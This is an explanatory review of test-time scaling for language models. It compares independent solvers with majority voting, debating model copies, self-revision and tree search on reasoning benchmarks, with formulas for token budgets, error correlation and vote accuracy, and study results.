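# Do communicating AI solvers beat independent solvers and self-revision on hard reasoning problems?

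## What are the ways to spend extra computation on a hard problem, and how can they be compared fairly?

Test-time scaling means giving a language model more computation while it works on a question, rather than training a larger model beforehand. The extra computation can go into one long attempt or many attempts, and several copies of a model can work on the same problem with or without seeing each other's work. Developers use all these methods in systems for mathematics, science and software, and researchers disagree about which gives the best results for a given amount of computation.

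Two studies disagree about whether communication helps copies of a model solve hard problems. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) compared voting among copies that answered separately with having copies read each other's answers and reconsider. The separate copies did as well or better in 93% of 980 settings. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), copies posted their findings in a shared directory, and a team of five solved puzzle games at the same rate as 33 copies working alone. Both results can be right, because the studies set different tasks, let the copies share different things and counted computation differently. A fair comparison therefore has to specify what the copies do, what counts as success and what computation is counted.

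### How a model works through a problem

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words, digits and symbols. It writes one token at a time. At each step it uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, then draws one token and adds it to the text. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one run, counting both the question and everything the model writes.

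A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Users had to ask earlier models for it, but developers now train reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, to produce a long chain of thought unprompted, often with reinforcement learning that rewards chains ending in a correct answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 81,920 tokens per answer on recent competition problems, and 16% of the answers from the open model gpt-oss-20b at its highest effort setting reached that limit.

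Two runs of one model on one question differ because each token is drawn at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If token *i* has score *s*ᵢ, its probability at temperature *T* is proportional to exp(*s*ᵢ/*T*). A token that scores one point above another is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn at a temperature of 1, and about 4.2 times as likely at 0.7. As the temperature approaches zero, the highest-scoring token becomes certain to be drawn. One different token early on can change the approach the whole solution takes.

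Experimenters want this variety. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) set the temperature to 0.4 because at zero their ten copies would have had nearly identical answers to discuss. Hariri and colleagues point out that runs can still differ at zero, because rounding in the arithmetic and the way a server groups requests can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

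### Four designs on one problem

Call one running copy of a language model, working on the whole problem with its own context, a solver. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, included this problem in 2025: find the sum of all bases *b* greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base *b* those numbers are *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7. Since 9*b* + 7 = 9(*b* + 7) − 56, the number *b* + 7 has to divide 56. It is also at least 17, which leaves 28 and 56. So *b* is 21 or 49, and the answer is 70. A solver that forgets that 56 divides itself will answer 21. One that forgets the condition on *b* will let in 1 and 7 as well and answer 78. (Current models rarely slip on a problem this easy. It stands in for harder ones.)

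In independent sampling, several solvers receive the problem and never see one another's work. Suppose nine of them finish, and five answer 70, three answer 21 and one answers 78. Self-consistency takes a plurality vote, in which the most common final answer wins even with less than half the votes, so it returns 70. But if most runs of this model tend to overlook 56, then 21 wins, and adding solvers makes that outcome more certain. The degree to which solvers are wrong on the same questions is called error correlation.

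Communicating solvers also work in parallel on the same problem, but they see some of one another's work before they finish. The most studied form is debate, which runs in rounds. Suppose three solvers answer 70, 21 and 21. In the next round, each solver gets a prompt with the question, its own last answer and the other two answers. The prompt in *When Debate Helps* (2026) shortens the peers' answers and asks the solver to verify them before it answers again. The two solvers that answered 21 might notice 56 in the first solver's list of divisors and correct themselves. The first solver could just as well see two peers agreeing on 21 and abandon the right answer. After the last round, there is a vote.

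Park and colleagues let their solvers communicate more loosely, without rounds or a vote. The solvers ran at the same time, for days in the longest experiments, and added their results and failures to a shared log. The researchers instructed each solver to claim a different approach at the start and to adopt a peer's only after seeing a clearly better result.

In self-revision, a single solver rereads and corrects its own earlier attempt. The solver that wrote 21 gets its solution back with a request to check it, but no outside information. It may list the divisors afresh and find 56, or it may follow its old argument line by line and confirm 21. Reasoning models do much the same inside a single chain of thought, so revising is hard to distinguish from thinking longer. *Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reprints a chain in which DeepSeek-R1 has to make 24 from the numbers 6, 9,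 9 and 10. The model tries and rejects one combination after another until it reaches 9 × 10 ÷ 6 + 9.

Tree search grows several partial solutions step by step, with a controller choosing which to extend. On the base problem, one opening step might rewrite the condition in terms of *b*, and another might start testing bases one at a time from 10. The controller scores both, keeps the better one or a few of the best, asks the model for several possible next steps from each, and repeats until some branch reaches an answer. Hariri and colleagues describe several sources for the scores:

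- the probability that the model itself assigns to the text so far
- a separately trained model that estimates how likely a partial solution is to end well
- trial completions, in which the model finishes the partial solution several times and the controller counts the successes

This method stops hopeless attempts early, but its scoring can also discard a good one. The branch that tests bases one at a time soon finds 21, which looks like progress, but that approach doesn't show when to stop. If the controller keeps that branch and discards the one using algebra, no amount of further computation on the remaining branch will recover the algebra.

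The designs combine freely, and a tree search that ends in a vote over its finished branches is common. In all of them, every solver attempts the whole problem. Splitting a problem into parts for different agents is a different approach that suits only a limited share of hard reasoning. Zhang and colleagues classified the steps in models' chains of thought that could have run in parallel. For DeepSeek-V4 on the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam, 65.5% of those steps were alternative attempts at the same thing, and the rest were separate parts of the problem.

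### Measures of success

The simplest measure is the accuracy of one attempt: the share of questions that a single run gets right, averaged over many runs. Majority-vote accuracy is the share of questions on which the most common answer among *k* solvers is right. Neither needs a verifier, meaning a check outside the solvers, such as a test or a score, that tells better solutions from worse ones. (The experimenter needs an answer key to mark the results, but the solvers can deliver an answer without it.)

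Best@*k* is the best result among *k* independent attempts, as picked by a verifier. When results are only right or wrong, researchers call it pass@*k*, the share of questions on which at least one of the *k* attempts succeeds. A user can obtain that best result if a verifier is available, such as tests for a program or a recorded win in a game. The user usually has no such check for a competition problem, so pass@*k* is then an upper limit on the user's accuracy, which the experimenter computes from the answer key.

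The ceiling, meaning the share of questions with at least one right answer among the samples, can be well above the share that a vote gets right. Hariri and colleagues drew 80 answers to each of 120 competition questions from the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507. A single attempt was right 75.6% of the time, and the vote over all 80 answers was right on 78.3% of the questions. At least one of the 80 answers was right on 91.7% of the questions.

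Team@k is the best result reached by *k* communicating solvers. Park and colleagues counted a game as solved if any member of the team cleared every level, and they applied the same rule to the independent solvers. Team@k therefore needs a verifier, as best@k does, and the two should be compared with each other. A vote at the end of a debate should be compared with a vote taken without debate. Comparing team@k with majority-vote accuracy would credit communication with gains that came from the verifier.

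### Budgets

A comparison has a matched budget when both designs may spend the same amount of a stated resource. Everything turns on which resource, and debate shows why. Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*, give a formula for its token cost. Take *n* solvers, *R* rounds, a question of *q* tokens and answers of *a* tokens each. The total is

*nRq* + *n*²(*R* − 1)*a* + *nRa*.

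The first term covers the question, which every solver reads in every round. The middle term covers the previous round's answers, including the solver's own, which every solver reads from round two onward. The last term covers what the solvers write. Doubling the number of solvers doubles the amount they write and quadruples the amount of answer text they read.

Three solvers that debate for three rounds write nine answers, so they generate as many tokens as nine independent samples. But the debating solvers also read 18 answers in total (12 if each skips its own), while independent solvers read none. The table compares the token counts for a 100-token question and 1,000-token answers. It also includes a single solver that writes nine drafts in a row and rereads only the latest.

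| | Nine independent samples | Debate, three solvers, three rounds | Self-revision, nine drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Tokens read | 900 | 18,900 | 8,900 |
| Total | 9,900 | 27,900 | 17,900 |
| Most tokens in any one context | 1,100 | 4,100 | 2,100 |
| Tokens written one after another | 1,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 |

Matching the debate's generated tokens gives the vote nine independent samples, but leaves out the tokens the debating solvers read. Matching total tokens counts that reading and gives the vote 25 samples.

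Measured token counts support the formula. Under the formula, six independent samples use about 40% as many tokens as a debate with three solvers and two rounds, not counting the tokens in the question. In most of Tian and colleagues' experiments, the figure was between 43% and 53%.

The number of tokens solvers read from each other depends on how much of their writing they share. Bertalanič and Fortuna cut each peer's reasoning to 140 tokens. With nine peers, a solver still read up to 1,260 tokens of their reasoning before writing an arithmetic answer of at most 350 tokens, and debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as the same solvers revising alone. With reasoning models, reading can be a small part of the total. If three solvers each think for 10,000 tokens and share a 500-token summary in each of three rounds, together they write 94,500 tokens and read 9,000 tokens of summaries.

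Each solver has a token budget separate from the total. Nguyen and colleagues treat the context window as a fixed allowance for both reading and reasoning, so the question and any messages reduce the room left to reason. With a 4,000-token window, the debate in the table would not fit, while each independent solver would have 3,900 tokens left for reasoning. Self-revision also leaves less room, because the solver has to reread its draft. A window of several hundred thousand tokens makes this constraint much looser.

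Ranking the designs by elapsed time gives yet another order. A model writes tokens one at a time, so a long chain of thought is slow even when many processors are free. Nine independent solvers can run in parallel and finish in about the time the slowest one takes. A debate has to wait for its slowest solver in every round, and nine successive drafts take nine times as long as one. Using more tokens can even shorten the wait. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Second Thought*, ran four extra streams of reasoning while an agent waited for a tool to respond. The streams used extra tokens, but in a timed replay the median task finished 10.9% sooner because the agent then had less to work out in sequence.

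Users notice the cost in money most directly, and it combines the other budgets. Providers usually charge less for a token read than for a token written. If a token read costs one fifth as much as a token written, the debate in the table costs about 40% more than the nine independent samples, although it uses nearly three times as many tokens. Some models cost a few cents per million tokens and others cost tens of dollars, and providers may charge different prices for the same model.

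Even a well-chosen budget can be hard to enforce. Park and colleagues gave every solver the same budget whether or not it belonged to a team, but by the end of the puzzle games the teams had written nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent solvers. They therefore also plotted success against time and against tokens written, though the latter omits the tokens that solvers read. Comparing designs at equal numbers of attempts can be unfair too, because a design may also call a verifier or a judge model, and those calls use computation.

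Commercial models are harder to compare fairly because their chains of thought are partly hidden. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives systems the same requested thinking budget because the token counts that providers report are unreliable. The requested budget is only a loose guide to how many tokens a model uses. When the request for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 100 tokens to 10,000, the study's alternative count of thinking tokens rose only from 89 to 1,267.

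### The benchmarks and how much room they leave

Most of the comparisons use a handful of public test sets:

- AIME and HMMT (the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament) are school mathematics contests with short exact answers. A year of AIME is only 30 problems.
- MATH is a collection of 12,500 older competition problems, and many studies use a 500-problem subset called MATH500.
- GPQA has multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at graduate level.
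- Humanity's Last Exam gathers expert-written questions from across the academic subjects.
- ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent into unfamiliar grid-world games without instructions, so that it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing.
- AppWorld sets everyday chores in simulated apps, which an agent carries out by writing code.
- Terminal-Bench sets tasks at a computer's command line, such as building software, and scripts check the outcome. Version 2.1 has 89 of them.

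The best models of late 2026 have largely solved several of these. Scores rose fastest on ARC-AGI-3. In spring 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra with software that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests. The same model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep.

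OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems far harder than anything in AIME, HMMT or MATH, so those three must be too easy to test such a model much further. Leading models had passed 90% on GPQA's hardest subset by the end of 2025. Terminal-Bench is now at version 4.0, but version 2.1 is still hard for less capable models. The three that Sun and colleagues tried completed between 39% and 51% of its tasks unaided.

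A saturated benchmark cannot separate designs because it leaves little room for improvement. If a single attempt already solves 29 of the 30 AIME problems, a better design can add at most one problem, or 3.3 percentage points, and scores vary by that much between runs by chance. A benchmark that is far too hard for the model also fails to separate designs, because they all score near zero.

Experimenters therefore choose a model to suit the test. Park and colleagues ran ARC-AGI-3 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved under 1% of the games in single attempts. They didn't use GPT-6 Astra because the games are easy for it. As a result, much of the evidence on communication comes from models much weaker than the best of late 2026. Applying that evidence to the strongest models requires assuming that a weaker model on a moderately hard problem behaves like a stronger model on a very hard one.

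## How far do independent solvers get without talking?

Independent solvers with a vote are the baseline that communicating solvers have to beat. The vote raises accuracy on a question if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. The gain levels off after a few solvers, because copies of one model tend to fail on the same questions. On hard mathematics, the solvers often produce a right answer that loses the vote. Better ways of choosing among the answers can recover some of these without the solvers seeing one another's work.

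### How self-consistency works

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method at Google. Researchers then usually used greedy decoding, which always picks the model's most probable next token and so produces one fixed chain of thought. Wang and colleagues instead sampled many chains at random and took the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning behind it.

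Taking the most common answer from 40 reasoning chains per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The method relies on different lines of correct reasoning agreeing on an answer more often than mistaken ones do. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability that the model gave to its chain. That scored 74.1%, no better than an unweighted vote, because the model gave right and wrong chains nearly the same probability.

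To count the answers, the program has to recognise 70 and 70.0 as the same answer, ignore chains that never reach one, and break ties. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) points out that with random tie-breaking, a second solver brings no systematic gain, because when two solvers disagree, the tie-break picks one of their answers at random. The method also needs short answers that can match exactly, so it does not work directly on proofs or programs.

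### When a majority beats its members

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of *n* solvers is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. For odd *n*, the probability that the majority is right is

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over every *i* greater than *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* solvers from *n*. For nine solvers, the sum covers the cases in which five, six, seven, eight or all nine are right. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 73% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority falls to about 27%. This is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. As the jury grows, its accuracy approaches 100% if *p* is above one half and zero if *p* is below.

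Majority voting takes many solvers to be reliable when each is right only slightly more than half the time. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that if each of *n* independent solvers is right with probability *p* above one half, the majority is wrong with probability at most exp(−2*n*(*p* − ½)²). This bound guarantees 99% accuracy with 231 solvers that are each right 60% of the time, but takes about 23,000 to do so if each is right 51% of the time.

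### Shared errors

Those figures assume independent errors. Let *r* be the correlation between two solvers' errors across a set of questions. It is 0 if one solver's failures reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if the two always fail together. Correlation makes the share of right votes vary more from question to question: its variance is 1 + *r*(*n* − 1) times what it would be with independent solvers. The group therefore counts as a smaller number of independent voters:

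effective number of votes = *n* / (1 + *r*(*n* − 1)).

With *r* = 0.3, nine solvers count as about 2.6. However many solvers join, the effective number never exceeds 1/*r*, which is about 3.3.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates accuracy from this number by treating the count of correct votes as normally distributed. By this estimate, nine solvers that are each right 60% of the time reach about 63% when *r* is 0.3, compared with 73% when *r* is 0. At an *r* of 0.3, an unlimited number of solvers would reach about 65%.

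Separate runs cannot influence one another, but their errors are still correlated because every run uses the same model on the same question, and some questions are harder for that model than others. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the rest, and every question has two possible answers. A single attempt averages 60%. A majority vote over many runs gets nearly all of the first half right and nearly all of the second half wrong, so voting lowers accuracy to about 50%. The normal approximation would never predict this drop for solvers that average 60%.

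A vote's accuracy therefore depends on the spread of difficulty as well as the correlation. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from three language models, assumes that success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. It proves that, under this assumption, the accuracy of a three-way majority falls steadily as the correlation rises. For voters that are right 60% of the time, it falls from 64.8% with independent errors to 60% with identical ones.

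Nguyen and colleagues estimated the correlation *r* among separate samples from five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. It was high, ranging from 0.34 to 0.66 on GSM8K and from 0.52 to 0.80 on MATH500. On MATH500, even an unlimited number of samples would count as only 1.3 to 1.9 independent votes. That fits the small gain Hariri and colleagues saw on competition problems, where a vote over 80 answers beat a single attempt by less than three points.

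Mixing models helps less than one might hope, because models from different companies can share most of their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. In the main test, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. The answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people, and Kohli chose many items on which people disagree, so the correlation might be different for mathematics problems with exact answers.

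### Scattered errors and a favourite wrong answer

Most mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, which makes it easier for the right answer to win a plurality. If solvers give the right answer 30% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the right answer wins a vote among enough solvers, even though most of them are wrong. If 40% of them give the same wrong answer, that answer wins instead.

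Nguyen and colleagues measure this with error concentration, *c*: the probability that a wrong solver gives the most popular wrong answer. The right answer leads if *p* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which is the same as

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

When *c* is 0.1, a solver needs to be right only a little over 9% of the time. On a four-choice question with errors spread evenly, *c* is one third and the threshold is 25%. When every wrong solver makes the same mistake, *c* is 1 and the threshold returns to 50%. Solvers who get the number-base problem wrong tend to answer 21, so a vote on it is less safe than the unlimited number of possible wrong answers would suggest.

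Voting can raise average accuracy slightly while making a right answer less likely on many questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) sampled 64 answers per question from each of two small models on the 198 questions of Diamond, GPQA's hardest subset. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy rose from 34.2% with one attempt to 36.9% with voting, but voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions. For Llama-3-8B, the average rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, and voting lowered the chance on 65.7%. The average can still rise because the gains on other questions are larger. If a model gets a question right 20% of the time, voting can lower its accuracy there by at most 20 points, but if the right answer is the most common one at 40%, voting can raise accuracy by up to 60 points.

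Agreement among the solvers did not show which answers to trust. On the questions where Qwen's answers agreed most, the leading answer was right only 52.5% of the time. Bahuguna also tested a rule that accepted the leading answer after eight samples if at least three quarters of them agreed, and otherwise voted over all 64. The rule used fewer samples but did not change accuracy.

### Right answers that lose the vote

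With a verifier, one success is enough, however rare. If an attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the best of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. Experimenters don't know *q*, so they run *n* attempts, count the successes *s*, and work out how often a random choice of *k* attempts would include at least one success:

best@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *s*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

The fraction is the share of choices that contain only failures. If six of 64 attempts succeed, a single attempt has a 9.4% chance of success. There are 41,664 ways to choose three attempts, and 30,856 of them contain no success, so best@3, the chance that at least one of the three succeeds, is 25.9%. The experimenter then averages this score over all the problems.

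Two models with the same single-attempt accuracy can have very different best@*k*. A model that is right half the time on every question has a best@5 of 97%, while one that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest stays at 50%. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the term "blind spots" for cases where the model never produces what a solution needs, so more samples cannot help.

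The gap between best@*k* and the vote is the share of problems where a right answer was present but the vote did not select it. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, drew 16 answers from each of three open models to 150 recent competition problems. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one of the 16 answers was right in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 in 43% of cases. In the other 57%, no method of choosing among them could have helped.

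On multiple-choice tests the gap is harder to interpret. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) drew 32 answers per question on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question. The gap was 22.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 10.8 for Qwen3-4B. Some of that is luck, since 32 samples from an unsure model will often include the right letter. The gap is much smaller when a model answers consistently. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) drew five answers per question on GPQA Diamond, and in 87.5% of cases all five were the same letter. A perfect selector would have added only 3 points to the accuracy of the first answer. A language model acting as selector corrected 5 of the 18 recoverable errors but replaced 15 of the 283 correct answers with wrong ones.

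### Choosing better than the vote

One way to choose is to trust the chains in which the model was more certain. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured certainty at each token by how strongly the model concentrated its probability on a few candidates. The most successful version averaged this over the last 2,048 tokens of each chain, kept the 10% of 512 chains with the highest averages and took a weighted vote. Earlier measures averaged over the whole chain, where a long confident stretch can hide a short uncertain one.

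A second approach has a language model compare solutions two at a time. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, found that a model grading its own solutions one at a time gives too many top marks. On one programming problem, it gave 12 of 16 solutions a perfect 10, although only four were correct. Grading solutions in pairs, with those with similar records matched as in a Swiss chess tournament, raised gpt-oss-20b's score on HMMT by 10 points over single grading, or about three problems out of 30. They also jointly trained a model to write programs and compare them. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, it beat a model trained to grade programs one at a time by 6.5 points.

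Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, ran a knockout tournament among eight solutions. A smaller model judged each match using five prompts, each on a different aspect such as logical soundness. The table compares the tournament and confidence filtering with a plain vote over the same answers. The two studies used different sets of HMMT problems.

| Selection method | Model | Test | Answers per question | Vote | With selection |
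|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence filtering (Fu and colleagues) | gpt-oss-120b | AIME 2025 | 512 | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Confidence filtering | DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 512 | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Confidence filtering | gpt-oss-120b | HMMT 2025 | 512 | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Tournament (Guan and Du) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | HMMT 2025 and 2026 | 8 | 50.5% | 54.8% |
| Tournament | GPT-5.2 | HMMT 2025 and 2026 | 8 | 26.9% | 39.8% |

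The gain on AIME is less than one problem in 30. DeepSeek-8B gained about four problems on HMMT, but gpt-oss-120b solved about one fewer with the same filter because it was confident in some of its wrong answers. Filtering also seems to need many chains. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tried similar measures with 128 chains per question, and they changed the vote only marginally unless the filter discarded 90% of the chains. With Qwen2.5-7B on GPQA, Bahuguna found that confidence in the answer token was higher on questions the model tended to get right, but did not distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

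Confidence is more dependable for saving tokens. Fu and colleagues also stopped each chain once its confidence fell below a threshold set from the first 16 chains, and stopped sampling once one answer held 95% of the weighted vote. On AIME 2025, this cut gpt-oss-120b's tokens by 84.7%, with slightly higher accuracy than the full vote.

Tournaments need extra compute for judging. Eight solutions take seven matches, and Guan and Du ran five judge prompts on each pair in both orders, because judges tend to favour a solution for its position. That makes 70 judging calls per question, each of which reads two full solutions. A plain vote could use those tokens for more samples, but the errors are so correlated that more samples would probably add little. The choice of aspects also mattered. When five general judgments per match replaced the aspect-specific ones, with the same compute, GPT-5.2 reached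 only 31.2%. Only the judge reads the solutions, so the solvers can use all their context for reasoning.

Sakai, Song and Larson (2026, *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*) used the reasoning text to combine answers without a judge. They drew 128 answers per question from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and divided them into 16 groups of eight. Each group puts part of its voting weight on its most common answer, depending on how well its members agree, and passes the rest to groups with similar reasoning. Those groups do the same with the weight they receive, until all of it is assigned to answers.

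On one philosophy question, ten groups chose the wrong option and six chose the right one. The six gave similar arguments, while the ten gave unrelated ones. The ten groups passed 53% of their delegated weight to the six, and the right answer won by 8.9 votes to 7.1. Across the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, delegation raised accuracy from 40.7% to 42.2%. Choosing perfectly among the groups' answers would have given 44.7%. Delegation fails when the model's arguments for a wrong answer are more consistent than its arguments for the right one, as happened on an engineering question.

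### Answers missing from the sample

When no sample contains the right answer, solvers have to generate a new one. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) trains a model to write a final answer from several drafts instead of only choosing among them. Ma and Zhang tested three sources of new answers. Each produced eight more responses, which overrode the original vote only if enough of them agreed on a different answer.

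Adding eight more chains of thought from the same model almost never changed the result of the vote. It worked better to have the model write eight programs to solve the problem, which the researchers then ran. When at least six programs had to agree, they corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and made no correct votes wrong. Chains of thought from a more accurate model corrected up to 9 per 100, but then there was no reason to keep the first model's vote. Adding 16 answers from an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to eight from a stronger model gave lower accuracy than a vote over the stronger model's eight answers alone.

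## Does one solver that thinks longer or revises its work do better than several?

A single solver can match several if it can use the extra tokens well. Revision helps most when first answers are often wrong and mistakes are easy to recognise. Reasoning models already check their work as they think, so another pass changes little. Repeatedly re-answering a question did worse than sampling independent answers when solvers had enough tokens to finish each attempt. On questions that require combining several facts, one chain of thought did about as well as five multi-agent designs with the same thinking budget.

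### Three methods called sequential

Researchers use the word "sequential" for three methods: thinking longer, self-revision and chained attempts.

A solver thinks longer by extending one chain of thought before it answers. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a way to force this, called budget forcing. When the model is about to stop thinking, the program blocks the marker that ends the chain and adds the word "Wait", which prompts the model to reflect on what it has written. In the longest runs, the program did this six times.

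Self-revision starts from a finished answer. The best-known method is Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023). The model answers the question, critiques its answer, and then writes a new answer with the old answer and the critique in its prompt. It can repeat the last two steps any number of times.

In chained attempts, a solver writes a series of full solutions and can see earlier ones as it writes, but gets no separate critique. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, tested two versions, one that shows the solver only its most recent solution and one that shows it all its earlier solutions. With reasoning models, the prompt usually leaves out the chains of thought behind those solutions because the chains are so long.

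### When revision pays

Let *p* be the accuracy of the first answers, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and *d* the share of right answers that it spoils. Revision then changes accuracy by

(1 − *p*)*r* − *pd*,

which is positive only if

*p* < *r* / (*r* + *d*).

An accurate solver starts with many more right answers than wrong ones, so even a small *d* can cancel a large *r*. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open models revise their answers once. The table applies the formula to the counts for three of those models on the 1,319 grade-school problems of GSM8K.

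| Model | First accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Break-even accuracy | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 64.6% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92.0% | 86.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | 91.5% | 92.2% |

Revision turned only one in 40 of Phi-4-reasoning-plus's right answers wrong, but the model still lost accuracy because its initial accuracy was just above the point where revision breaks even. This is not a clean test of a reasoning model, because Zhang limited its thinking to 1,024 tokens and about half of its first attempts reached that limit.

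Large gains can also come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates answers that a marking program could read both before and after revision from those it could read only before or only after. In small and mid-sized models, nearly all of the change in accuracy came from formatting. Formatting may also have contributed to Llama's gain, since Zhang marked unreadable answers as wrong and 17.4% is a very low score on grade-school problems.

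Early optimism about self-revision faded when Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback. Some earlier gains had depended on the answer key, which a user doesn't have. Zhang's results are more mixed. One round of revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but for only 10 of 28 on GSM8K. The wording of the request also mattered. In a separate BoolQ test with 11 models, instructions that pushed harder for a change of answer led models to change more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

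Revision is more dependable when a solver can easily check its answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logical formulas and asked for true-or-false values that would make each formula true. Such values can be hard to find, but a solver can check them by substituting them into the formula. Revision raised Mistral Large's accuracy from 34.6% to 65.0% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%. No model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

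Revision helped much less on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where a solver has no simple way to check its answer, even though the models also wrote a critique before revising. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of all its answers but changed 9.3% from right to wrong, which was more than a quarter of those it had right at first. Its accuracy rose from 34.2% to 35.4%. With so many changes in both directions, the revisions look more like fresh guesses than corrections. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a second independent attempt, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain came from rereading.

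In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared self-revision with several independent attempts, using recent reasoning models on 60 hard mathematics problems. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 in one attempt and 48 after a critique and revision. Of the two additional solutions, one corrected a wrong answer and the other replaced an empty first output. Qwen3-Next-80B solved 31 before revision and 30 after. With three independent attempts, Flash solved 50 problems by voting and 52 when it read all three and chose one.

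Independent attempts also cost more than revision, because Flash could stop after its critique if it found nothing wrong. Revision added 4.5 cents to the average cost of a problem, voting 9.3 cents and choosing 12.5 cents. All three cost between $1.25 and $1.40 for each additional problem solved. With gains of only two to six problems, the differences could easily be chance, so the results don't show that either approach is better value for money. They suggest that the gains from one round of revision run out sooner.

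Frequent self-review hurt performance more in tasks where actions change the environment. When Flash reviewed its progress every two turns in AppWorld, it completed 55 of 160 chores, down from 78. Experimenters also use self-revision as a control for debate, to check whether a solver would have improved as much by revising its answer alone.

### Opposite results for chained attempts

Sharma and Chopra (2025) found in *The Sequential Edge* that chained attempts beat independent ones in 43 of 45 settings and tied in one. Gu and colleagues found that independent attempts did better in both mathematics and programming. The two teams used some of the same types of tasks, but their set-ups differed in several ways.

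| | Sharma and Chopra | Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | gpt-oss-20b and 120b, Qwen3-30B and 235B Instruct, Kimi-K2 Instruct | Qwen3-8B and 14B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 14B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro |
| Tasks | AIME 2024, AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench |
| Attempts in a chain | 3, 6 or 9 | Up to 8 |
| Length limit | 4,096 tokens per attempt | A context of 32,000 tokens, or no set thinking limit for Gemini |
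| What they matched | Maximum tokens written | Number of solutions |
| Final answer from a chain | A vote over its attempts | The last attempt |
| Design ahead | Chained attempts | Independent attempts |

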